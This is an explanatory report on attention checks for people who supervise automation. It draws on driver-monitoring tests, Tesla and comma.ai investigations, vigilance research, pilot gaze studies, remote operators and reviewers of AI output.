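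The cars with cameras gave their first alert about 50 seconds sooner on average than the cars without them. At 63 mph, a car covers about 1.4 kilometers in that time. Both cars with cameras alerted the driver in under ten seconds on average, according to Autoblog (2022). Darkness made no significant difference to either kind of check. Bellon reported for Reuters that the Hyundai did worst and the Tesla second worst.

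AAA also reported that drivers were engaged for about five times as much of the time in the cars with cameras. This mostly restates the difference in delay, because the researchers always paid attention for five seconds after an alert. If one car warns after 8 seconds and another after 58, the engaged shares are:

5 / (8 + 5) ≈ 38 percent

5 / (58 + 5) ≈ 8 percent

That is already a ratio of nearly five. The figure does not measure how long an ordinary driver keeps watching the road after an alert, or whether the driver looks away again sooner in the fourth week.

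The test favored the steering-wheel systems in one respect, because the researchers kept their hands off the wheel, which those systems can detect. The systems might never alert a driver who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel. Such drivers seem to be common, since *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* recorded 16 daily Autopilot users for three days and found no relation between where they looked and whether they kept their hands on the wheel.

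Kazmierczak (2022) noted in a presentation of AAA's results that neither kind of check disabled the driving assistance. A distracted driver could therefore repeat the cycle of alert and response for the whole ten minutes. Drivers who deliberately tried to get around the checks succeeded for minutes at a time with both kinds, though for less time with cameras.

Faster alerts don't stop people from trusting the car too much, either. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) describes an IIHS survey in which 53 percent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise had the camera, but it was also the system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may have impressed them more. Some may also have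 relied on the alerts to tell them when to look up.

### Do crashes fall?

More distraction doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes, because a car that keeps its lane and following distance makes some lapses harmless. Reagan and colleagues point out that eating or using a phone should be safer with this support than without it, all else being equal. It is still unclear whether drivers do so much more of these things that they cancel out the benefit.

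The best evidence so far concerns partial automation as a whole. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) studied whether partial automation in BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 reduced rear-end and lane-departure crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already achieve. She measured crashes per mile traveled. According to Automotive Fleet, the data were police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022.

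Cicchino analyzed limited-access highways, where drivers are meant to use these systems, separately from other roads. The other roads serve as a control. If cars with partial automation also crashed less on slow city streets, where it is rarely on, the cause would probably be something other than the automation, such as who buys these cars or what other equipment they have.

She found no convincing benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance features. IIHS said this agreed with a 2021 study of insurance claims for the same vehicles by its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute. Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats."

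Cicchino couldn't tell whether the system was on when a car crashed. If drivers used it for only a small part of their highway mileage, the miles they drove without it could hide a real effect in either direction. In the Volvo trial, people drove manually for more than 60% of their highway time even though they had just learned to use the automation.

The study also can't show whether attention checks prevent crashes. BMW and Nissan both relied on steering force in this period, so the study doesn't compare cars with driver cameras to cars without them. A proper test would compare the same model with the same driving assistance before and after the carmaker changed the attention check. Results from company fleets would also need careful interpretation, because an employer may start coaching drivers when it installs cameras, and the coaching could explain any fall in crashes.

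IIHS employs Cicchino, funded the Autopilot trial and supported the Volvo one. It has some stake in finding that existing safeguards against inattention fall short, because it rates carmakers on those safeguards and the Autopilot study promotes the ratings. The insurers that fund IIHS have no obvious reason to want a negative result, since they would save money if partial automation prevented crashes. AAA, which ran its own test, also campaigns for better driver monitoring.

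### Tesla's changing checks

Tesla ought to be a good source of evidence because it has changed its attention check several times on cars already on the road. For years the check relied on steering force alone, and Tesla later added the cabin camera.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to better ensure that drivers pay attention when using Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it. A fix could prevent many crashes and still leave some, so those crashes don't prove that the recall failed. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot before and after it, and on what kinds of road.

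Tesla still says that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, its more capable Level 2 system, require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. But many owners say the systems let them take their hands off for extended periods, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). When the car allows this, it relies almost entirely on the camera to check attention. In principle that could be an improvement, since the Autopilot trial showed that a nudge of the wheel is weak evidence of attention. But it also leaves the car with less other evidence to use when the camera can't see the driver's eyes.

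In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US transportation secretary to act on reports of sleeping Tesla drivers. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show drivers asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards for when something blocks the cabin camera, visibility is poor, or sunglasses or a hat interfere with detection.

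We can't tell from the videos how often drivers fall asleep. People post striking clips, some of which may be staged, and most drivers who doze off aren't filmed. A clip of a few seconds might also end before an alert begins. A longer one would be more worrying, because closed eyes are among the easiest things for a driver camera to detect. If a driver really sleeps through a minute of travel, either the camera missed it or the car did too little in response, and those failures need different remedies.

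NHTSA also has two large open investigations of Full Self-Driving, but they mainly concern how the car drives. In one, covering 3.2 million vehicles, the agency is examining whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. It opened the other, covering 2.9 million vehicles, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. Both are indirectly relevant to attention checks, because a car that makes mistakes without warning needs a more watchful driver.

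Tesla's history doesn't isolate the effect of any one check because too many things changed at once. The cars in the Autopilot trial alone ran 12 software versions. A later version may drive better, warn differently and attract different users, any of which could change how often people crash.

### An add-on system under investigation

An attention check is harder to oversee when the carmaker didn't install the driving system. The company comma.ai sells the Comma Four, a $999 device that uses open-source software called openpilot to add automated driving features to an existing car. Barrientos reports in *Federal Probe Opens Into Aftermarket Self-Driving Hardware After Three Deaths* that NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 into five crashes linked to the device, in which three people died.

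It isn't yet clear what part, if any, the device's driver camera played in the crashes. Investigators are considering whether forks, which are modified versions of the software, were a factor. Because the code is open, people can change it and share their versions, so two cars with identical hardware may drive differently and warn the driver at different times. Investigators would have to establish which version each car was running before they could learn anything about the attention check from these crashes.

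## Can anyone supervise a reliable machine for long?

Better cameras and better-timed alerts only help if people can watch a reliable machine. Bainbridge doubted that they can, based on experiments that began during the Second World War. In those experiments, people whose only task was to watch for rare events began to miss more of them within half an hour. A driver could therefore pass a camera's check by looking steadily at the road and still get worse at noticing that the car has failed.

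### Two hours in front of a clock

British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines had to watch a radar screen for hours. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. For two hours, an observer watched a hand like a clock's move around a plain white background in regular jumps, and had to report the occasional double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives a rate of about 12 double jumps per half-hour, so if the hand jumped once a second, about one jump in 150 was a double.

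Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on the crews of armored vehicles. Later studies with other tasks found that at least half of the total loss came in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50. Even at the start, observers missed roughly 15 to 30 percent of the signals.

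A road differs from a clock in ways that should make it easier to watch. The chapter on armored vehicles cites experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once and hardly got worse over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. Clearer signals help too. In the US Army experiments reported in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963), people noticed 95 percent of the swings of a meter needle but only 82 percent of the times a lamp in a ring failed to light. A stopped truck is easier to see than either, but the driver can't see that the car has failed to detect it and has to infer this from the car not slowing down.

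### Why a better machine gets a worse supervisor

People act on a doubtful impression more readily when they expect the event. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to vigilance since the 1960s, makes this precise. Suppose every moment gives the observer an impression of some strength. Ordinary moments average 0 and real signals average d′, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The observer reports a signal whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. If a share p of moments contain a signal, and a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is:

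threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

If one moment in 100 contains a signal, the best threshold for an observer with a d′ of 3 is about 3.0, and the observer detects 49 percent of signals. If one moment in 1,000 does, the best threshold rises to 3.8 and the observer detects only 21 percent, even though their eyesight is just as good. Missing a stopped truck is much worse than braking unnecessarily, so a sensible driver would use a lower threshold and detect more signals. But a tenfold drop in the number of failures would still raise that threshold by the same amount.

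Some experiments fit this account well. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were more common, people detected a greater share of them and also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell the disks apart did not decline during the session. Other researchers have found a decline, and the dispute is still open. Bergum and Lehr compared 24 signals an hour with 6 and found that the rate mattered in only one of several experiments. They called it a minor factor.

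Observers may also stop attending to the display because they look away, fall asleep or daydream. The cause matters for an attention check because a camera can detect eyes that are closed or pointing elsewhere, but it can't detect that a driver now needs stronger evidence before reacting.

Failures on the road are far rarer than signals in these experiments. Mackworth's observers had 24 signals an hour, while a car that requires the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles would fail only once in about 17 hours at 60 mph. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the automation on would face a failure every month. If the car were ten times as reliable, failures would be ten months apart. After another tenfold improvement, they would be more than eight years apart, and many owners would sell the car before they ever had to intervene.

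A more reliable car may still be safer overall, even if its driver supervises it less well. Suppose one car fails 100 times over 100,000 miles and its driver catches 95 percent of the failures, letting five through. If a more reliable car fails ten times over the same distance and its driver catches only half of the failures, five still get through. Worse supervision cancels out the improvement only if the share of failures the driver misses rises by the same factor as the number of failures falls. A tenfold improvement in the car's reliability could plausibly make driving it safer or more dangerous overall.

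### Automation that behaves the same way every time

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how a machine's record affects the person checking it. Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions of a PC flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they also had to watch for any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

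After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. The researchers called this the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. But the constant group included people whose routine was constantly poor. The comparison therefore supports the idea that people stop checking a consistent machine, not specifically a good one, though a partly automated car on a familiar highway is usually both.

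When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This is encouraging for attention checks, because a Level 2 driver on a highway officially has little to do except monitor, and the competing task is often one the driver has added, such as using a phone or choosing a playlist. A check that stops drivers from adding such tasks could return them to monitoring alone, the condition in which people did well. It is less certain that they would keep doing well, because failures have to be far more common in a half-hour session than they are on a commute.

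### What Google's commuters did

Google's trial of highway automation let people use a real car for weeks. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), it began in autumn 2012 with Google employees who volunteered and didn't work on the project. They drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention 100 percent of the time. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew a camera was filming them.

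One volunteer turned around at 65 mph to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Others put on makeup, according to Paresh Dave's 2017 report for Reuters, which dates the filmed tests to 2013. All the volunteers said the system made their commute less tiring, and one now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. This may be a sign that they weren't supervising, because watching for rare signals is hard work. In the studies that the National Research Council chapter reviews, people were more tired, strained and irritated after doing it than before. But driving in heavy traffic is tiring too, so the volunteers could have felt better even if they had watched the road.

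Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but the time people need to take over was a problem. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 mph, a car travels about 500 meters in 17 seconds. Google had seen highway automation as a quick way to bring a product to market, but within days of finding that someone had napped, it decided to build only cars that need no driver. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

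The trial is weaker evidence against attention checks than it sounds. Google didn't publish how many volunteers misbehaved or how often, and its post mentions a camera that recorded people but no alert when they looked away. Much like Uber's operator in Tempe, the volunteers had been given a rule, had promised to follow it, and were being recorded. The trial does show that these measures aren't enough, even for people who know their employer can watch the video. Turning around to find a laptop also isn't a vigilance decrement, because Mackworth's observers were still trying to watch when their performance declined.

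### Feedback for the watcher

Mackworth found that telling his observers how they were doing could reduce or even eliminate the decline, as could a telephone call or a half-hour break. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Supporters of attention checks can argue that the laboratory observer sat alone with no feedback, whereas a driver monitored by a camera gets feedback within seconds.

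Bergum and Lehr tested several kinds of feedback on National Guard trainees. Twenty small lamps in a ring lit up one after another, and the trainee pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. This signal came about once in 1,200 steps. In one experiment, 20 trainees watched alone for 135 minutes, while another 20 each got about four visits from a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant, who pointed out any signals they missed. The supervised trainees detected significantly more signals, but they too got worse over time. The visits combined feedback, company and the presence of a superior, so we can't tell from this experiment which helped.

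Feedback alone helped less. A green light for each signal detected and a red one for each signal missed brought no significant improvement, though the results trended toward improvement. Paying trainees 20 cents for each signal they detected, and docking them the same for each miss, helped for only the first 20 minutes. When the payments stopped, those trainees did worse than people who had never been paid. In another experiment, trainees also had to respond to extra lights or switch off a tone, much as a train driver presses a vigilance button. This didn't help them detect the real signals.

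An alert from a driver monitoring system breaks the monotony, as the telephone call did. But the driver learns only that they looked away, whereas Mackworth's observers learned from their feedback how well they were detecting signals. A car can point out a hazard the driver missed only if the car has detected it, and a supervisor is there for the hazards it hasn't detected. A driver who never looks away gets no alerts, so doesn't get even that break from the monotony.

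These experiments give some support to Uber's decision to put a second person back in its test cars. Pairs of trainees who were free to tell each other about signals kept up a high rate of detection for 90 minutes, while people working alone got worse. Part of the pairs' advantage is arithmetic, since two people who each catch 70 percent of signals would together catch 91 percent if their misses were unrelated. In practice the misses may be related. When pairs watched side by side without discussing the signals, partners tended to perform similarly, even though Bergum and Lehr had assigned the groups at random.

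### Keeping the driver's hands busy

Another answer is to give the driver some of the steering back. With shared steering, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same wheel. The driver can feel which way the automation is turning the wheel and can push against it without switching it off. Since the driver is always steering a little, taking over when something goes wrong is a smaller change.

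Shared steering keeps the driver involved, but it is less precise than automation alone. The automation must hold the wheel loosely enough for the driver to push it, so the car drifts further before the automation brings it back. In *Sharing Control with Haptics* (2012), Mulder, Abbink and Boer had 42 people drive through curves in a simulator. Compared with manual driving, shared steering cut the largest sideways error by 11 percent, with less steering effort from the driver. Automation alone cut the error by 35 percent.

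Those figures describe cornering and don't show that the drivers would have caught a failure. Most of the drivers who crashed under the hands-on rule in the Volvo experiments had their hands on the wheel, but were only holding it while the car steered. Shared steering should do better when the car steers wrongly, because the driver feels the wheel pull the wrong way. It would have done little in San Antonio, where the car steered correctly but didn't brake. Parasuraman and colleagues' results also suggest some caution, since people missed failures when they had manual work alongside the monitoring.

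### Rationing the automation

If people can watch well for only a limited time, a car could limit how long they have to watch. Bergum and Lehr gave trainees ten minutes outside the booth after each half-hour of watching. Their detection stayed high and almost constant throughout, while trainees without breaks got much worse. In a study described in the National Research Council chapter, soldiers on sentry duty became slower to spot targets over three hours, and the researchers suggested limiting a turn to an hour or less.

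A car can't give its driver a ten-minute break, but it could return the steering to the driver for a while after half an hour of automation, or sooner if the driver's glances begin to wander. Driving by hand isn't rest, so the laboratory result on rest breaks may not carry over. Manual driving would at least end the monotony, and Bainbridge wanted plant operators to take manual control for part of each shift anyway, to preserve their skills. Existing lockouts, such as Autopilot's, use manual driving as a penalty.

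A driver being locked out for inattention is not ready to drive, and may need many seconds to take over, the delay that worried Google. The system therefore has to keep steering until the driver is looking at the road with hands on the wheel, or else stop the car.

Some safety limits work whether or not the driver is paying attention. The NTSB criticized Ford for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking and for not requiring speed-limiting assistance to be on during partial automation. The driver in Philadelphia was using partial automation at 72 mph in a work zone where the limit was 45 mph. The agency found that if she had kept to the limit, the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe. Preventing the automation from running at 72 mph there would also have required less vigilance from her.

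### The moral crumple zone

If most people will eventually do a job badly, it matters who gets the blame when they do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in such a job a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to a failed automated system can take the blame for it, even if that person had little control over what the system did, and that this protects the system and the company that built it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

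The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, whose design choices had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. But she was streaming a television show, which was a choice rather than a lapse that anyone would suffer after an hour of watching. Elish's argument is stronger for a supervisor who was trying to pay attention but missed something.

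An attention check could make this worse, because it records where the supervisor was looking and when. A company can use that record to show that the supervisor was warned and looked away anyway. If the check also works poorly as a safeguard, its main effect may be to provide evidence of who was at fault in a crash.

But the same record can also be evidence against the designer. In San Antonio, the NTSB faulted the driver for being distracted and relying too much on the automation, but the record of his glances also led it to criticize the way Ford's timer reset. Without the gaze data, investigators would have known that the driver failed to brake, but they would have had little reason to examine the timer.

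This defense works only if the record exists, is accurate and reaches someone outside the company. The NTSB found that because no federal rule requires cars to record data on partial automation, crucial information is inconsistent and often unavailable to police, safety investigators, regulators and even the carmakers. An inaccurate record could also wrongly clear a driver or a design. In Philadelphia, it took a test with a stand-in driver to show that looks the system recorded as directed at the windshield could have been at a phone.

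## Attention checks on pilots, remote operators and reviewers of AI output

An attention check should be easier to run in an airliner than in a car, because the pilot is a trained professional in a fixed seat, the instruments don't move, and the airline can require calibration. But researchers have tracked pilots' gaze mostly in simulators, and the systems that check on pilots in flight mostly detect whether they press buttons. The evidence on remote operators and people who review AI output is even more limited.

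### Wrong labels on the flight display

An airliner's autopilot and automatic throttle work in modes, each with its own rules for controlling speed, direction or height. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active, and a green box appears briefly around a label that has changed. The researchers found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes.

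A missed mode change matters because the mode determines what the aircraft will do next. A Boeing 747-400 cruising in VNAV PTH starts its descent automatically at the planned point, but in VNAV ALT it stays at its present height until the pilot intervenes. The aircraft flies level in both modes before that point, so the pilot can't tell from its altitude which mode is active.

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the gaze of 20 experienced 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flying from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The second pilot was part of the experiment, so the results describe one person's monitoring rather than a normal crew's.

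*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent only 2.5 percent of their time looking at the mode labels. Three times during the flight, the researchers displayed a label that made no sense at that moment. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it, but a pilot noticed that the label was wrong in only one of these 30 to 36 cases.

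These false labels had no effect on the aircraft, so a pilot could have noticed one, seen that the flight was going as planned, and said nothing. In another event, which did have consequences, the automation switched to VNAV ALT when the pilots entered a new cruising altitude. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode but didn't change it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft then failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why.

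A rule that required a look at the label would have flagged seven of those 16 pilots and passed the other nine. Some of the nine may have read the label correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Better training might have helped them, but looking at the label for longer wouldn't have.

Gaze can still identify pilots who haven't checked at all. In one study that Sarter reviewed, pilots never looked at 40 percent of mode changes. Pilots who check a change usually do so within 10 seconds, and they tend to miss any change they haven't looked at within 20. A cockpit system could therefore start a timer at each mode change and prompt a pilot who hasn't looked in time. A US patent, *Methods and Apparatus for Determining Pilot Awareness of a System-Initiated Change*, covers a similar idea, in which software tests whether the pilot's gaze has rested on the relevant part of the display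 for a required time. The patent doesn't show that any aircraft uses this method.

For each false label in the 747 experiment, such a system could have prompted the eight to ten pilots who didn't look at it, but it would have counted most of the others as aware. The required viewing time would also be hard to set, because the pilots' glances at the labels averaged 0.4 seconds. A longer requirement would flag many pilots who had read the label, and a shorter one would accept almost any glance.

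### Many right places to look

A driver watching the road ahead is usually looking in roughly the right place, but pilots have to divide their gaze among several instruments and can neglect one while looking at another that also matters. Sarter describes an example from a 2013 study of go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The pilot flying concentrated on the vertical flight path for 22 seconds, and the aircraft strayed sideways. Neither pilot noticed, although both would have passed a check on whether they were watching their instruments, because the other pilot was looking back and forth between the flaps and the airspeed.

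Mumaw and Billman list a measure better suited to this problem, the time since a pilot last looked at a particular instrument. It would have revealed the neglect in the go-around. But the acceptable gap between looks is much shorter when climbing away from a runway than when cruising over an ocean, and it also depends on how the pilots divide their duties. Sarter regards this as the main obstacle to live feedback based on gaze, because the software would have to determine whether a way of scanning was right for that pilot at that moment.

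Some evidence suggests that looking in the right place helps pilots find faults. In a simulator experiment with six Airbus A320 crews, researchers secretly made the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings drift apart. Pilots who spent more time checking their colleague's display found the fault sooner. Six crews is a small sample, and good pilots may both check more and diagnose faster.

A second pilot doesn't necessarily notice what the first one misses, either. The few studies that compare the two suggest that they look at different instruments during takeoff but monitor in nearly the same way during approach, when both could neglect the same instrument.

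Airlines have been working to introduce eye tracking into pilot training, where some of these problems matter less. An instructor who sees that a trainee hasn't looked at the airspeed for a while can judge whether that was reasonable and ask the trainee about it afterwards. Mumaw and Billman still advise against relying on gaze alone. They suggest exercises in which an aware pilot would have to act, for example by changing the mode before the descent. They call the right control action perhaps "the gold standard" for evaluating attention and awareness.

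Some researchers hope to tell whether people take in what they look at by measuring microsaccades, tiny involuntary movements the eye makes while fixed on something. Their rate seems to fall as mental work increases and to rise with visual attention. Sarter notes that the approach needs more validation, as well as equipment that takes around 1,200 readings a second, about 40 times the rate of a 30-frame-per-second camera.

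### One pilot flying, the other asleep

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would still handle takeoff and landing. During the cruise, no colleague would be there to notice if the lone pilot fell asleep or became ill, so the aircraft would need another way to detect this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a research project on whether extended minimum-crew operations could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

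Zon and Reolen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that these operations can't currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. They listed detecting an incapacitated pilot among the main gaps, along with the loss of cross-checking and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up. The aircraft makers had not given them details of planned monitoring systems, so the conclusion covers only the technology the researchers could examine.

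A human colleague is a demanding standard for monitoring equipment because a colleague can notice sweating, pale skin or a strange input to the controls, and can ask the pilot a question. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that matched this range. A camera could detect closed eyes much sooner than a colleague, though. In a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realize that something was wrong, and 90 seconds on average.

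Sleep should be the easier case for a camera to detect, and it is probably the more common one. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, analyzed survey responses from 6,300 pilots. Of the 4,161 who described a type of incapacitation they had seen or experienced, 39 percent mentioned fatigue, more than any other cause. Pilots who worry about fatigue may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't establish how often it happens. In a small simulator experiment for the same project, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while only one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

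Sensors must work for long periods in changing light, even when the pilot wears sunglasses, has drooping eyelids or turns between displays. Roelen and colleagues warn that a sensitive system produces many false alarms. A system tuned to avoid them may react only after the pilot has been asleep, or dead, for several minutes. A false alarm also does more harm here than in a car, because it could wake the other pilot, who is resting.

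Roelen and colleagues argue that a failure to detect incapacitation should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, following the rules for certifying large aircraft. Pilots in the survey reported taking over from a subtly incapacitated colleague once every 1,667 flight hours on average, or about 60 times in 100,000 hours. At that rate, a monitoring system could miss only roughly one case in 60, and a detector with 95 percent sensitivity would miss three. The survey average is probably too high, because some pilots gave extreme or symbolic figures, but a lower rate would still leave little room for missed cases.

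Systems already available for aircraft take the simpler approach of checking for pilot activity. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if the pilots don't use certain switches or the radio for a set time. It doesn't display the message below 20,000 feet or during a climb. Garmin sells a system for aircraft flown by a single pilot that can respond to a lack of activity by diverting to the nearest airport and landing.

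These are forms of indirect monitoring, like measuring force on a steering wheel, and they work badly during a quiet cruise, when an alert pilot may not need to touch anything for a long time. Airbus was developing a similar monitor in the early 2000s, and a study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that inputs alone weren't enough and suggested adding measurements such as eye movements.

Zon and Roelen also consider having a cabin crew member look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot became incapacitated at a random moment between visits, the average wait for the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times the human colleague's average in the 1971 study. A brief visit might also miss a pilot who is awake but confused, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

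After a system detects inattention, the supervisor still needs time to respond. A distracted driver can look up within a second or two, but a sleeping pilot may need up to 35 minutes to recover from the effects of sleep. The autopilot would have to keep the aircraft safe in the meantime. In a safety bulletin, EASA warns that if a lone pilot becomes incapacitated, an aircraft can fly unmonitored for a prolonged period even with modern equipment.

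EASA now wants manufacturers to prove monitoring technology first in cockpits that still have two pilots. This is sensible because the second pilot is still a safeguard and can confirm whether an alarm was right. According to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025), the agency had aimed for 2027. Some of the research is at a very early stage. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a consortium led by Collins Aerospace is working on a safe return to land after pilot incapacitation. Its target is a formulated concept, which is level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale.

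### Remote drivers and control rooms

Remote operators do different jobs, and an attention check that suits one may be useless for another. A remote driver steers one vehicle while watching video from its cameras. Remote assistants, such as Waymo's, answer requests from vehicles that otherwise drive themselves. A control-room operator may oversee a whole fleet, such as the driverless trucks in a mine.

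Of these jobs, remote driving is the most like ordinary driving. Screens replace the windshield, and the operator has to watch them continuously. A camera should track gaze more easily in an office than in a car, since the light is steady and there is no direct sun. But the operator may be looking attentively at an old picture. If the video arrives half a second late, a vehicle traveling at 50 km/h is about seven meters ahead of where the screen shows it. An attention check would have to be combined with a check on the video link, because a gaze record looks the same whether the picture is live or frozen.

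A remote assistant has little to watch between requests. As with a Level 3 driver, being present, awake and quick to respond matters more than watching a screen. The company can measure response times without a camera, and can review whether the advice was right. A timer that warned assistants for looking away between requests would mostly produce false alarms.

Supervising a fleet, like flying on instruments, means dividing attention among several things. An operator who divides their time equally among ten trucks looks away from each one 90 percent of the time, and a limit on looking away from any one truck would have to allow for this. The time since the operator last checked a particular truck, or last looked at an unanswered alarm, would be more informative. That measure would still have to account for the truck's situation, because a truck in an empty yard needs less checking than one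 approaching a crossing.

Safety staff who sit inside test robotaxis have roughly the duties of a Level 2 driver, so a driver camera can be used on them directly. Uber installed one with a chime after the Tempe crash. Mines have also used driver cameras for years in trucks that still have someone at the wheel. Caterpillar has sold them a system that uses Seeing Machines' technology to detect drowsy and distracted drivers. But success with a driver in a cab doesn't show that a camera can tell whether someone in a control room is supervising ten driverless vehicles.

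There is little public evidence on whether attention checks make remote supervision safer. Fewer alerts over time wouldn't show that they do, since operators could learn to keep their eyes on a screen without paying attention, just as Autopilot drivers learned to nudge the wheel. A better test would be to simulate failures and record whether operators respond in time.

### Checking an AI system's output

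People who review AI output, such as diagnoses, code or loan recommendations, usually sit at a screen, where eye trackers work best. For someone 65 cm from the screen, an error of half a degree moves the estimated gaze point by about 6 mm, roughly one line of text. An error of 4 degrees, which is typical of a neural network working from webcam images, moves it by about 4.5 cm. A tracker accurate to half a degree can therefore show which sentence a reviewer has probably read, while a webcam can show little more than which part of the page they looked at.

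However, a reviewer can read a sentence without judging whether it is true. The pilots in the 747 experiment had a task similar to an AI reviewer's, because they had to notice when a short piece of machine-produced text was wrong. They were experienced and the text was in a familiar place, yet nearly all who looked at the false labels accepted them. Similarly, some radiologists looked straight at the gorilla in a lung scan and didn't report it.

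Some errors are omissions, which a reviewer cannot see on the screen. A program may lack a security check, or a summary may leave out a fact that would change a decision. A reviewer can read every line and still miss the omission, because noticing it requires knowing what should have been there. They may work that out while looking elsewhere.

Longer looks aren't necessarily better. In an experiment that Sarter reviews, Brams and colleagues asked 30 airline pilots and 28 people with no flying experience to find faults on an instrument panel. The pilots looked at each instrument more briefly, probably because they needed less time to understand it. Participants who performed poorly searched more exhaustively. Requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each paragraph could therefore penalize experts and pass people who didn't understand the text.

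A reviewer also has no single place to watch, as a driver has the road. Someone checking code may need to open another file or run a test, and a doctor checking a diagnosis may need the patient's history. An employer could in principle apply minimum required attention here by listing in advance what the reviewer has to consult. That could work for a routine form, but writing the list for an unusual case might take as much work as the review itself.

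Gaze tracking could at least detect when a reviewer skipped some or all of the material. If a radiologist approves a scan without looking at half of it, the gaze record is good evidence that the review was incomplete. Merchant suggested this use in 1967 for analysts checking photographs. For text, ordinary software logs can show some of this without a camera, for example that a reviewer approved a 30-page report after four seconds or never opened the source it relied on.

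There is little evidence on whether gaze predicts which AI errors reviewers will wrongly accept. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in realistic work and comparing how often reviewers accept errors they looked at with how often they accept errors they didn't. Without that comparison, an employer can't know how well a record of attentive reading predicts whether a reviewer caught the errors.

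Planted errors could also serve as the check itself, much as airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of bags. They measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is what the employer wants to know. They may also improve performance, because people are more willing to flag items they are unsure about when errors are common. If planted errors raised the share of faulty items from one in 1,000 to about one in 100, the observer in the signal detection example would catch about half of all errors, including real ones, instead of 21 percent.

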